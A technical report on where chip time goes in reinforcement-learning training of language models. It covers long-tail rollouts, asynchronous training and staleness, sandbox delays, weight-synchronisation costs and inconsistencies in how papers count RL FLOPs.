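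A large batch is almost certain to include a slow rollout. If 2% of rollouts take more than an hour and their durations are independent, a batch of 64 has a 73% chance of containing one, and a batch of 512 almost always does. A synchronous step with a batch of 512 would last over an hour, at least five times as long as the median rollout.

The load on the chips changes a great deal during a synchronous step. At the start, fitting the rollouts into memory is difficult because each one's KV cache can grow from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes. If the scheduler admits enough rollouts to fill the memory immediately, their caches soon outgrow it, and the system has to delete some and recompute them later. If it admits only as many as will fit at full length, much of the memory stays empty for minutes. Qin and colleagues recorded frequent cache deletions early in the rollout phase of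 a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model.

The batch shrinks as short rollouts finish, because new ones can't start until the weights are updated. Answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, and many systems send all of them to one server, so some servers finish early while others are still running several long rollouts.

Near the end of generation, a handful of long rollouts occupy machines that could serve hundreds. Idle chips can't generate the second half of a rollout early, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chips read the weights from memory for only a few rollouts at a time, so utilisation falls far below the ceiling for decoding.

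If the trainer has its own chips, they sit idle during generation, and the generator's chips sit idle during training. Many systems avoid this by using the same chips for both jobs, but servers that finish generating early still have to wait for the others.

### What synchronous runs lose

He et al., a team that includes ByteDance engineers, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs with veRL, an open-source RL framework. With answers limited to 16,000 tokens, rollouts took 91% of the time on mathematics and 84% on code. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, rollouts took over 95%.

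The monitoring data show that chips sat idle during part of the rollout phase, which a large rollout share does not by itself imply. In one step on mathematics problems, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the phase. In systems such as veRL, He and colleagues put the overall idle share at more than 46% of GPU time.

Qin and colleagues, from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured three production workloads. Rollouts took 84% of each iteration for Moonlight, 63% for the 72-billion-parameter vision-language model and 87% for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Training took 14%, 31% and 10% respectively, and sending out new weights took the remaining few per cent. In the vision-language workload, a few very long groups accounted for nearly half of the rollout time.

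The clearest measurement of this long tail comes from Xu and colleagues, who ran DeepSeek-R1 on 16 H20 chips, starting with 16 rollouts per chip (256 in all). For 30 to 80% of the rollout phase, only eight or fewer rollouts remained, each already more than 40,000 tokens long. That is an average of at most half a rollout per chip.

Xu and colleagues also tried to use the spare chips. When few rollouts remained, their system split the arithmetic for each one across several chips and switched to 8-bit numbers, which shortened the rollout phase by only 5 to 10%. Qin and colleagues likewise found that adding idle machines often helps little and can slow a rollout down, because the machines spend more time exchanging data. The lost time is therefore hard to recover once few rollouts remain.

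Most of these figures come from researchers who built a remedy and had reason to study workloads where the problem was severe. Other measurements are lower. *TIDE* (2026) examined systems that use the same chips for both jobs, on database queries and mathematics problems, and found that idle and poorly used chips together wasted 17 to 40% of the GPU-hours in each step.

The loss was smaller again in *Athanor* (2026), which describes AI agents running post-training experiments over four days. Chips spent 155 of the 3,315 GPU-hours below 10% utilisation while waiting for the longest rollout in a batch. GRPO took about 40% of the total, so this waiting accounted for roughly 12% of the hours spent on RL. The loss depends on how long answers can get, how many rollouts share a batch and how the system divides its chips.

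### Letting generation and training overlap

Asynchronous RL reduces the waiting by letting the generator keep running while the trainer computes. Chen and colleagues describe PipelineRL, the method that has become standard in open-source training. The trainer sends new weights to the generator while rollouts are still in progress, and each rollout continues from where it was, using the new weights. Reflection AI, the company that built Beam, sent new weights after every update, so a six-hour rollout could contain text from many versions of the model.

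The drawback is that the training text can be stale, meaning that an older version of the model wrote it. The standard algorithms assume that the current model wrote it, so training may encourage or discourage behaviour that the model would no longer show. Chen and colleagues list several ways in which a rollout can become stale. It may have started under old weights and waited in a queue, or the weights may have changed halfway through. When the model uses tools, a newer version may also have to continue from half-edited files that it would not have produced itself.

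In Beam's run, the tokens came from weights that were on average five versions behind the trainer's. Reflection AI tracked the gap with the KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The median per token was 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ immediately after a restart, when the generator had the current weights. Staleness thus made the mismatch about two and a half times as large, but from a very low starting level, and training remained stable. Reflection AI had no synchronous run for comparison, so it is unclear from these figures whether Beam would have learned more from fresh rollouts.

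Researchers disagree about how much staleness matters. He et al. consider a lag of one step widely proven to be harmless, but object to systems that allow longer lags. Qin et al. write that many practitioners still prefer synchronous training because it converges best and is easier to debug. They also warn that in asynchronous training, short rollouts finish first and can fill the early batches, so the model at first learns mostly from easy or brief answers. Chen et al. consider synchronous training too wasteful to be practical at scale.

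Asynchrony also adds work, because caches computed with the old weights no longer match the model after an update. Beam's generator kept the old cache until the current turn ended, then processed the entire context again with the new weights. Over 94% of input tokens came from the cache, yet for much of the run the chips processed more uncached input tokens, including new tool output, than they generated. Prefill uses the chips' arithmetic units efficiently, so some of the time that asynchrony saves goes into extra FLOPs.

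### Trainers that wait anyway

Overlapping generation and training keeps the trainer busy only if the generator supplies rollouts as fast as the trainer consumes them. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis published four experiments with open models on software tasks, and in all four the trainer ran out of rollouts.

The first used Qwen3-235B, with 64 H200s for training and 192 for generation. Each batch contained 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 problems, with at most 32,000 tokens each, and the trainer accepted rollouts up to 16 updates old. The generator delivered 1.95 rollouts per second, while the trainer could process 2.75, so the trainer waited 30% of the time and reached an MFU of 10.5%. Without waiting, its MFU would have been at most 15%.

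That run also discarded 60% of the rollouts it started. To avoid waiting for the slowest ones, the system launched more rollouts than it needed and dropped the unfinished or failed ones once the batch was full. Chen and colleagues report the share of rollouts discarded, and the share of tokens may have been higher. For example, if ten rollouts start together at the same speed and the system keeps the first four to finish, each of the other six has by then produced at least as many tokens as the longest one kept. Rollouts that failed early would lower the share of tokens.

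The second experiment used GLM-5, another large open model, with 128 H200s for training and 128 for generation. The tasks were too easy. All 16 rollouts succeeded on 55% of the problems, which left every advantage in those groups at zero. The system filtered those groups out, although generating them had taken as much work as generating any others. The trainer waited 74% of the time and could have processed five times as many rollouts as it received.

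Easy tasks explain only part of that wait. If every group had been useful, the generator would have delivered about 2.2 times as many rollouts, and the trainer would still have been idle more than half the time. Generation was also slow and became slower during the run. Tool calls rose from 20 to 51, and the model wrote more in each turn, so the contexts grew longer.

Choosing tasks of the right difficulty can therefore save hardware time. Reflection AI started with several million tasks for Beam and kept nearly one million, removing those that its model almost always or almost never solved. The right difficulty changes as the model improves, so developers have to keep adjusting the selection.

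The cost of an idle trainer depends on how many chips it occupies. Multiplying the trainer's share of the chips by its waiting time gives the share of the whole system's chip time that the wait consumed:

| Experiment | Trainer chips | Generator chips | Trainer's waiting time | Share of all chip time lost to the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, up to 32,000 tokens | 64 | 192 | 30% | 7.5% |
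| GLM-5, up to 64,000 tokens | 128 | 128 | 74% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B, up to 128,000 tokens | 32, later 48 | 24 | 30–60% | 17–40% |
| Qwen3-235B, slow rollouts paused | 32 | 64 | 60% | 20% |

Moving chips from the trainer to the generator would shorten the wait, but the trainer needs enough chips to hold the model and its batch. The best split also shifts during a run. Reflection AI changed the size of Beam's trainer several times, and the ratio of generation chips to training chips varied from 3.9 to 5.4. The company also launched more rollouts when the trainer ran short of them and fewer when staleness increased. Launching more than the servers could handle only made each rollout slower.

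### Time spent on tools and sandboxes

Rollouts on software tasks also spend time outside the model, running commands and tests in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that the system creates for each attempt. A generator chip can work on other rollouts in the meantime, so a slow tool doesn't necessarily leave it idle. But the paused rollout may still take up memory, as it did in Beam's system, which leaves less room for others. A slow tool can also make a short rollout delay the whole batch.

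*Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for RL, reports that waiting for data took 65 to 78% of each trainer step in three production training campaigns. To find the cause, the service's developers traced 3,734 steps of one campaign, along with three controlled experiments, and checked how the rollout that ended each wait had spent its time. Obtaining a sandbox for that rollout took at most 0.9% of the step. Obtaining a second sandbox for grading took 4.5 to 6.8%, or 1 to 2% when the service kept some ready in advance.

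Running the tests took longer, at 8 to 11% of the step with one test suite and 38% with two. Removing these delays might speed up training by less than that, because another rollout could then become the slowest.

Sandboxes can waste far more hardware time when the service reaches its limits. The third SemiAnalysis experiment trained Qwen3-235B on GB300 chips with up to 128,000 tokens per rollout. Between 3 and 8% of rollouts hit that limit, and one rollout took 7,500 seconds (about two hours). When the team tried to run 960 rollouts at once, some sandboxes failed and others took an hour to start. With only 96 at once, the generator ran inefficiently. The cause was a resource limit on the team's sandbox account, which left chips waiting for a reason unrelated to the model's arithmetic. After the provider raised the limit, the team confirmed that the service was stable with many sandboxes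 running at once.

### Dropping, pausing and reordering slow rollouts

Oversampling means launching extra rollouts and keeping the first to finish. Always discarding the slowest answers trains the model mainly on problems with short solutions, so oversampling works best with a careful rule for which rollouts to drop.

Gao and colleagues avoid this bias in RollPacker by postponing the slow prompts. In a normal round, the system starts 25% more prompts than it needs and 25% more answers for each, then keeps the fastest. It queues the prompts it cut off, and when there are enough to fill a batch, it runs a special round with no cut-off. The long answers then delay each other rather than the normal rounds.

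Under these settings, a normal round starts about 1.56 times as many rollouts as it keeps, so it discards 36% of those it starts. The extra rollouts barely slowed the others, because memory bandwidth limits decoding and the chips had spare arithmetic capacity. On the code task, five consecutive steps took about two-thirds as long as under veRL. With further improvements to the system, training ran 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as under veRL, and the model's accuracy was nearly identical. RollPacker therefore performs more FLOPs per training step but uses less chip time.

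Pausing a slow rollout and resuming it in a later batch avoids throwing the work away. Moonshot AI used this technique, called partial rollout, for Kimi K2. He et al. point out that the cut-off is hard to choose, because an early one means old versions of the model will have written much of the text, while a late one still leaves chips idle.

The fourth SemiAnalysis experiment tested partial rollouts on software repairs, where the sandbox and its files have to be preserved during a pause. The software paused unfinished rollouts whenever a batch of 64 was complete and whenever new weights arrived. It also deleted their caches, so resuming a rollout meant processing its whole context again. The trainer still waited 60% of the time. The model also solved relatively few tasks, which Chen and colleagues suspect was partly because it had to continue from file changes that an earlier version had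 made.

Better scheduling can shorten the wait for the slowest rollouts without dropping any or pausing them for a later batch. Answers to the same prompt are usually similar in length, so Qin and colleagues' system runs one answer early to estimate how long the rest of the group will take, and starts the long groups first. It also breaks rollouts into chunks and moves them between servers as memory fills up, and uses text from other answers in the group for speculative decoding. In tests on 256 H800s, it generated rollouts up to 2.04 times as fast as a well-tuned synchronous system and cut the delay from the slowest ones by 72 to 94%.

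He et al. instead use a prompt's history to estimate answer lengths. Only 2 to 4% of answers change much in length ranking from one pass through the data to the next, so the scheduler can give a server long rollouts in one step and short ones in the next. The servers don't have to finish each step together, but training then lags generation by a step.

When rollouts use tools, throughput also depends on which server handles each turn. *WAR* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sends each turn, when possible, to a server that already holds the cache from earlier turns. This avoids repeated prefill, and it raised throughput on 16 H100s by up to 1.6 times under heavy load.

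### Computing gradients before the batch is complete

*ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the trainer's wait without introducing any staleness. In GRPO, the advantage of a rollout depends on the average reward of its group, which isn't known until the last rollout has a score. But the trainer can do most of the computation before then, because most of it goes into the gradient, which specifies how to change each weight to make that rollout more probable. The gradient doesn't depend on the other rollouts' rewards, which only affect the factor it is multiplied by.

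For a group of *m* rollouts, let *r* be a rollout's reward, *H* its gradient, μ the average reward and σ the standard deviation. The update from the group is:

update = (1/*m*) × sum of [(*r* − μ) ÷ σ × *H*]

Since μ and σ are the same for every rollout in the group, this equals:

update = [(sum of *r* × *H*) − μ × (sum of *H*)] ÷ (*m* × σ)

The trainer can build up both sums as rollouts arrive, one gradient at a time. When the last reward is known, it combines the sums in one step that takes little compute, then updates the weights. Every rollout still comes from the current model, and the result is mathematically the same as in a synchronous run. Peak memory on each trainer chip rises from 117.0 to 122.8 GB.

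Kang and colleagues tested this with Qwen-3.8-27B on eight B200 chips, four for generation and four for training. Each update used 256 rollouts, eight for each of 32 software-repair tasks. In the synchronous version, generating and checking the rollouts took 650 seconds and training took 646, so the training chips were idle for 49.5% of each step. With ThunderSync, only 20.5 seconds of training work remained after the last rollout finished. A full step, including the time to send out new weights, took 688 seconds with ThunderSync and 1.91 times as long in the synchronous version.

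On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the synchronous run reached a score of 74.01% after 233.5 GPU-hours, and ThunderSync reached the same score after 121.3. Dividing those hours by eight chips and by each run's step length gives about 80 updates in both cases. Both runs therefore trained on about the same number of rollouts and needed about the same FLOPs, but the synchronous run occupied the chips for 1.9 times as long. The trainer's average MFU was 24.0% in the synchronous run and 45.9% with ThunderSync, because each ThunderSync update did the same arithmetic in roughly half the time.

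The experiment also measured the effect of staleness. An asynchronous version, in which the trainer worked one update behind the generator, ran almost exactly as fast as ThunderSync. After 128 GPU-hours, however, it scored 2.47 percentage points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 1.52 points lower on Terminal Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks. Chip time per update doesn't reflect this difference in how much the models learned from the same hardware.

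Overlapping generation with training can at most double the speed, and only when the two stages take equal time. The speed-up shrinks when one stage is much longer than the other. GLM-4.7-Flash uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so its trainer had little work to overlap, and the speed-up was 1.64 times. For the Qwen model on H200 chips it was 1.63 times, because training took longer than generation. All of these runs used a single eight-chip server, and Kang and colleagues have yet to extend the method to larger systems.

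## What does it cost to send new weights to the generating chips after each update?

Slow decoding and waiting make an RL run occupy chips for longer than its FLOP total suggests. Weight synchronisation, which copies the updated weights from the trainer to the generator, adds more time. Pretraining has no such stage because its chips update the weights in place and use them for the next batch. Those chips constantly exchange data, but measurements of pretraining utilisation already include that time.

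### What happens after an update

The trainer and the generator store the same model differently. The trainer divides the weights among its chips in a way that suits computing gradients, usually in 16-bit or more precise numbers. The generator divides them in a way that suits decoding, often in 8-bit numbers. In the standard method, an update goes through these steps:

1. The trainer chips exchange their pieces of each table of weights until they have the complete table.
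2. The software converts the table to a standard layout that most open-source generation programs can read.
3. The generator pauses, and a trainer chip broadcasts the table to every generator chip.
4. Each generator chip keeps the part it needs. According to vLLM (2026), a chip in a group of eight keeps one-eighth of each table and discards the rest.
5. The generator rounds the weights to 8 bits if necessary, and often packs several tables together to suit its fastest routines.
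6. The generator discards the KV caches that it computed with the old weights and resumes. Any unfinished rollout has to process its context again first.

Steps 1 to 5 use chip time and network capacity but almost no arithmetic. Rounding a trillion weights takes a few trillion operations, which one H200 could do in a few milliseconds at peak speed. Only rebuilding the caches in step 6 adds a noticeable number of FLOPs.

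### Calculating the transfer time

Two formulas give the approximate cost:

transfer time = weight bytes ÷ effective bandwidth

lost share = transfer time ÷ step time

The effective bandwidth is the rate at which the system delivers one complete copy of the model to the whole generator. A model with one trillion parameters in 8-bit precision takes up 1,000 GB. If the step time includes the transfer, the results are:

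| Effective bandwidth | Transfer time | Lost share, 5-minute step | Lost share, 30-minute step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GB/s | 50 seconds | 17% | 2.8% |
| 200 GB/s | 5 seconds | 1.7% | 0.3% |

These shares assume that all the chips stop during the transfer. If the trainer can keep computing, only the generating chips are idle.

The lower bandwidth is close to what standard broadcasts achieve. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports 53.3 seconds to broadcast an 8-bit version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) reports 86.1 seconds to broadcast a 1,600 GB model. Both work out to about 19 GB/s. Each chip in Prime Intellect's system has a 50 GB/s network connection, so the broadcast ran at less than half the speed of a single connection while dozens of others were mostly unused.

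Prime Intellect also calculates how fast the transfer could be if every connection worked at once. With 64 trainer chips and 32 generator chips, each trainer chip sends 25 GB and each generator chip receives 50 GB. At 50 GB/s, receiving takes one second.

### How much of a step it takes in practice

*CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) measured synchronous runs in which training and generation took turns on the same chips. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) recorded the software's preparation time for generation, which included waking the generation program as well as transferring weights. Qin and colleagues timed the weight update in Moonshot AI's production workloads.

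| Run | Answer length in tokens | Share of time spent on new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: 8B model, short coding tasks | 70 on average | 21% |
| Yang and colleagues: 8B model, mathematics | 658 on average | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues: 14B model, mathematics, reasoning mode off | 1,600 on average | 7% |
| Yang and colleagues: 14B model, mathematics, reasoning mode on | 8,516 on average | 1% |
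| Cheng and colleagues: 8B model, first stage | at most 4,096 | 15% |
| Cheng and colleagues: 30B mixture-of-experts model, first stage | at most 4,096 | 5% |
| Qin and colleagues: Moonlight, a 72B vision-language model and Kimi K2 | a few hundred to 96,000 | 2%, 6% and 3% |

The transfer's share of step time falls as answers get longer, because a transfer takes roughly the same number of seconds however much the chips generate. In the first stage of the CantoneseLLM run, the 8B model's steps lasted about 65 seconds, and preparing for generation took nearly 10 of them. In the second stage, which allowed sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, the median step took 462 seconds, of which generation took 80.8%. If preparation still took about 10 seconds, its share had dropped to 2%. For the 30B model, generation took 86.6% of an 889-second step in that stage.

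Gholipour and colleagues ran their own test with Qwen3-32B, over 60 steps on 16 Huawei Ascend processors. Rollouts took 49 to 58% of the time, so scoring, updating and synchronisation together took the remaining 42 to 51%. This gives only a loose upper limit on synchronisation's share.

In well-engineered runs with long answers, weight synchronisation is the smallest of the three losses. It takes 1 to 6% of a step, whereas researchers have reported that chips in synchronous runs sit idle for about 12% to over 46% of GPU time. Slow decoding wastes even more time, since a chip that decodes a long context at a third of pretraining's utilisation needs three times as long for the same FLOPs.

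However, the transfer takes up a larger share of each step as developers reduce the other losses. Prime Intellect had cut its steps for trillion-parameter models to under five minutes on 28 servers, but the transfer still took 60 to 90 seconds, at least a fifth of each step.

### Faster transfers

A broadcast sends the same data across the network many times while most trainer chips do nothing. LMSYS replaced the broadcast with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without using that machine's processor. Every trainer chip takes part in the transfer, and each generator chip receives only the weights it needs. This cut the time to update Kimi K2's weights from 53.3 seconds to 7.2 seconds.

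That test used 32 eight-chip servers for training and 32 for generation. If all 512 chips were idle during the update, it took 7.6 chip-hours with the broadcast and about one with RDMA. Over 10,000 updates, the difference would be roughly 65,000 chip-hours, with almost no change in the FLOP total.

The method needs an extra 32 GB of ordinary computer memory per trainer chip, and it saves time only for large models. The update time for Qwen3-235B-A22B fell from 10.8 seconds to 3.2, but a 9-billion-parameter model updated no faster, and the time for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model rose from 2.5 seconds to 4.2.

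Prime Intellect also uses RDMA, but its generator chips fetch the weights from the trainer themselves. The trainer and generator arrange the weights differently, so to locate each piece, the software runs the generator's normal loading routine once with empty placeholders, records every operation, and works out which bytes each chip needs. It reuses this plan at every update and rounds one group of weights to 8 bits while the next group arrives.

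This cut the update from 86.1 seconds to 9.3. Much of the remaining time was spent getting the generator chips to agree on when to pause. Chips that share a mixture-of-experts model can't stop one by one, because the others would wait forever for their results. The software checked for agreement only once every 32 decoding steps, and checking at every step cut the update to 3.9 seconds. The chips had kept generating text while they waited to pause, so this last change mostly delivered the new weights sooner and saved little idle time. Prime Intellect has not yet established whether the more frequent checks slow generation.

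Moonshot AI's open-source tool, described on PyPI's *Checkpoint Engine* page, copies the weights into the chips' memory, broadcasts them and lets each generator chip load the part it needs. It saves time by overlapping the copying and broadcasting, but this takes extra chip memory, so the tool runs the stages one after another when memory is short. Moonshot says updating Kimi K2 on thousands of chips takes about 20 seconds. In its benchmarks, the update took 14.4 seconds on 16 H20 chips and 16.0 on 256, so adding many more copies of the model lengthened it by only 1.6 seconds.

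### Sending less

Most weights don't change between one RL update and the next, at least in the rounded form that the generator uses. A page from the conference organiser AI Engineer attributes this to Adam, the most common training algorithm. Adam scales each change so that its size depends mainly on the learning rate, a setting that developers keep very low in RL.

For example, a common 16-bit format represents numbers near 0.01 in steps of about 0.00006. Cheng and colleagues trained their 8B model with a learning rate of at most 0.000001, which would move each weight by about a sixtieth of a step. If the exact values are spread evenly between steps, such an update changes the rounded value of fewer than 2% of the weights near 0.01.

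Gholipour and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of weights changed per step with AReaL-DTE, a system that sends only the changed weights. Synchronisation became 6.8 to 7.6 times as fast for models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, and 19.9 times as fast between separate clusters, where connections are slower. The system still sends a full copy from time to time.

Developers can also train a small adapter and leave the original weights fixed, though this restricts how the model can change. The usual method, LoRA, adds two narrow tables of weights to each large one and trains only those. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of width 64 (the width that Cheng and colleagues used for their 30B model) has about 3% as many weights. If the generator can apply the adapter itself, the trainer only has to send the adapter. LMSYS used LoRA for RL on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters,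 with the trainer and the generator on the same chips. In 12 hours, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 43.3% to 76.7%.

Sending weights less often also spreads the transfer time over more updates, but it makes the rollouts staler. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation*, using a related training method that learns from freshly generated answers. They trained adapters on small models with eight A100 chips and sent weights after every one, two, four or eight updates. For their 8B model, throughput stayed between 3.35 and 3.61 samples per second and was lowest at the longest interval, while average staleness rose from 4.4 to 7.9 updates. Each transfer took little time, so sending weights less often could not save much.

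### Training and generating on the same chip at once

Yang and colleagues built a system, CTRL, in which every chip trains and generates at the same time. On an H100, the circuits that do most of the model's arithmetic were active 10% of the time during decoding alone, 56% during training alone, and 51% when both ran together. Training was therefore using capacity that decoding had left idle.

CTRL fits both training and generation into memory by keeping the trainer's weights in the computer's main memory and moving them through the chip a few layers at a time. New weights therefore travel only a short distance. The generator keeps decoding while the trainer prepares them, then stops briefly to load its share. On four H100s, loading took 1.2 seconds, compared with 5.8 for a standard synchronous system. On consumer RTX 4090 chips, it took about 0.3 seconds instead of about 10.

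The faster transfer made little difference by itself in the H100 test. When Yang and colleagues made CTRL train and generate in turn, it processed 5,129 tokens per second, compared with 5,159 for the standard system, although CTRL's weight update was almost five times as fast. Letting training and generation overlap raised throughput to 7,303 tokens per second, but the rollouts were then two updates old.

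On short coding tasks, where transfers and other fixed overhead take up most of a step, CTRL was 1.71 to 2.24 times as fast as the better of two asynchronous systems. On tasks with long reasoning, it was 1.11 to 1.54 times as fast. All these tests used models with 8 or 14 billion parameters on a single server, so they don't show how well the approach works for models that span many servers.

### Rebuilding the caches

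The transfer times do not include the prefill that follows a weight update when rollouts are still in progress. A synchronous run avoids this prefill because every rollout finishes before the weights change. In an asynchronous run, the prefill can take longer than the transfer.

In the earlier example, eight H200s hold 106 rollouts of Qwen3-235B-A22B in memory, each with 32,000 tokens of context. Reprocessing one of those contexts takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs for the weights and 1.6 × 10¹⁵ for attention. Reprocessing all 106 takes 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, which would occupy the eight chips for 40 seconds at peak speed or 100 seconds at 40% utilisation. LMSYS transferred the same model's weights in only 3.2 seconds.

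If new weights arrived every five minutes, the rebuilding alone would take at least 13% of the generator's time. Real rollouts are at different stages when an update arrives, and shorter contexts take less work to rebuild. The generator can also postpone the rebuilding, as Beam's did.

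## How are the FLOPs of a reinforcement-learning run counted?

Most published FLOP totals for RL runs include only the work of generating tokens and training on them, and researchers disagree about what belongs under each. These totals leave out the arithmetic needed to rebuild a cache.

### The usual formula

Recent papers extend the rule of six to RL in this way:

RL FLOPs ≈ 2N × generated tokens + 6N × tokens trained on

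N is the number of active parameters. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, so it uses a third as many FLOPs as training on one. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a study of RL on hard problems, uses this formula and includes prompt tokens in both terms. The two token counts can differ because a system may discard some rollouts before training.

If a run generates and trains on the same number of tokens, each token takes 8N FLOPs, and generation makes up a quarter of the total. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) estimates 0.35 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for generation and 1.07 × 10¹⁸ for training in a GRPO run with 32 rollouts per prompt. Generation's share of the chip time is usually much larger. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) found that, at the same batch size and maximum length, generating rollouts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model took substantially longer than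 a forward and backward pass, although the formula gives generation only a third as many FLOPs.

Many RL algorithms need extra forward passes. Some penalise the trained model for drifting too far from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before RL. Running the reference model adds 2N FLOPs per token, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts 10N per token with a reference model and 8N without one.

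GRPO also needs the probability that each token had under the version of the model that wrote it. If the trainer calculates this in a separate pass, that adds another 2N FLOPs per token. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs at 10N, or 5.3 × 10¹⁷ at 12N, for a run that generated 14.3 million tokens with a 3.09-billion-parameter model.

Other papers use different multipliers. *sGPO* (2026) counts passes totaling 10N but uses 12N as a cautious upper bound. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts 8N for GRPO, including a reference model but no separate term for generation. *BREAD* (2025) counts only 6N. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) gets 10N without a reference model because it includes the separate probability pass. Published totals for identical rollouts can therefore differ by a factor of two, and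 papers that use the same multiplier may be counting different work.

The formula can also affect which training method looks efficient. The sGPO method generates eight answers to every question before training, to reduce the compute needed for training. The paper's case for this rests on a sixfold gap between the 2N FLOPs counted for a generated token and the 12N counted for a training token, which include 2N for generating it. Suppose that generation runs at 10% utilisation and the other passes at 40%. The chip time for a generated token would then be enough for 20N FLOPs at peak speed, and the chip time for a training token enough for 45N, which reduces the gap to a factor of 2.25.

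### How much each choice moves the total

Take an invented example. A model with 20 billion parameters, all active, and a width of 5,000 learns tasks that take ten turns. In each turn it receives 1,000 tokens of input, such as the task or a tool's output, and writes 1,000 tokens. A finished rollout has 20,000 tokens, half of them written by the model. Each update uses 500 rollouts, ten for each of 50 tasks:

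- generation: 2 × 20 billion × 5 million tokens = 0.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs
- training: 6 × 20 billion × 10 million tokens = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs
- total: 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was.

| Change | Total (10¹⁸ FLOPs) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Add a reference-model pass | 1.80 | +29% |
| Include 750 discarded rollouts of the same length | 1.70 | +21% |
| Skip training on 20 of the 50 groups, which give no learning signal | 0.92 | −34% |
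| Include the input that the generator reads, with a perfect cache | 1.60 | +14% |
| Include the input, and reread the whole context every turn | 3.40 | +143% |
| Include rejected speculative tokens, one in four | 1.47 | +5% |
| Include attention | 2.05 | +46% |
| Include a judge model of the same size | 1.82 | +30% |
| Count an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, with generation in 8 bits | 1.30 | −7% |
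| Include the processors that run the environments, at full speed | 1.46 | +4% |

**Discarded rollouts** never reach the trainer, so they use only 2N FLOPs per token. In the example, the system discards 60% of the rollouts it starts, the same share as in SemiAnalysis's first experiment. The generator does 2.5 times as much work as it would with no discards, but total FLOPs rise by only 21%.

**Groups with no learning signal** lower the total only if the system removes them before training. Otherwise the total stays at 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, even though the model learns nothing from those groups.

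**Rereading context** makes the largest difference. Without a cache, the generator processes 1,000 tokens before the first turn, 3,000 before the second and 19,000 before the tenth, for a total of 100,000 tokens in a rollout that ends at 20,000. The effect is small for single answers. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) calculates that rereading a 1,024-token prompt in each of four rounds of sampling adds only 0.55% to the FLOPs.

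A count based on finished rollouts can miss more of the compute when a task has many turns. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters trained a model to do legal research. The software sends the model the entire conversation again at every turn. How much of it the chips have to process depends on the cache, which the count does not capture.

**Rejected speculative tokens** barely affect the total because generation is a small part of it. The example assumes that the model checks four tokens at a time and keeps three.

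**Attention** adds half as much arithmetic as the weights do in training, by the ratio *T*/8*D* from the first section (20,000 ÷ 40,000). In generation it adds a quarter as much, because the context averages half its final length. Attention's share would be larger for a mixture-of-experts model with the same number of layers and attention heads but fewer active parameters.

**Judge models** add 30% in the example, where the judge reads each rollout in full and writes 1,000 tokens about it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* excludes judge calls from its total, while *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) includes them and also gives GPU-hours. In *RLPE* (2026), which trains a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts, two of the five chips in each run are used only to serve a second model that grades rollouts.

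**Lower precision** changes the count only if one weights operations by the bit width of their numbers, which is rare in published totals. **Environment processors** mostly run code and tests, which need few floating-point operations. The table's 4% is therefore a high estimate, because it assumes two processor cores per rollout working for ten minutes at 10¹¹ FLOP/s each.

### Do research findings depend on the unit?

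Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured the same training runs in five units. They trained Qwen3-4B on logic puzzles where the model has to find the one statement that follows from a list of facts. They varied the depth of the proof (its number of chained steps) and the kinds of logical rule it could involve. For each combination, they recorded how much training the model needed to solve 90% of new puzzles.

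The number of RL updates grew as a power of the depth, so that updates ∝ depth^γ. The exponent γ shows how fast the cost rises. Wang and colleagues then fitted the same relation to generated tokens, tokens trained on, FLOPs by the formula above, and GPU-hours:

| Rules allowed | Updates | Generated tokens | Tokens trained on | FLOPs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If–then" only | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.55 | 1.44 | 1.38 |
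| Adding "and" | 1.67 | 2.06 | 2.35 | 2.26 | 2.40 |
| Adding "not" | 1.77 | 2.12 | 2.32 | 2.26 | 2.33 |
| Adding "or" | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.72 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
| Adding "for all" | 2.60 | 2.97 | 3.19 | 3.12 | 3.09 |

In every unit, a power law fitted well and the training needed rose faster with depth when the logic was richer, although "and" and "not" were too close to rank. With the richest logic, doubling the depth takes about 6 times as many updates but nearly 9 times as many FLOPs. Each update takes more computation on deeper puzzles because they have longer prompts and tend to draw longer answers. Wang and colleagues prefer to count updates because they want to separate how quickly the model learns from how long the texts are.

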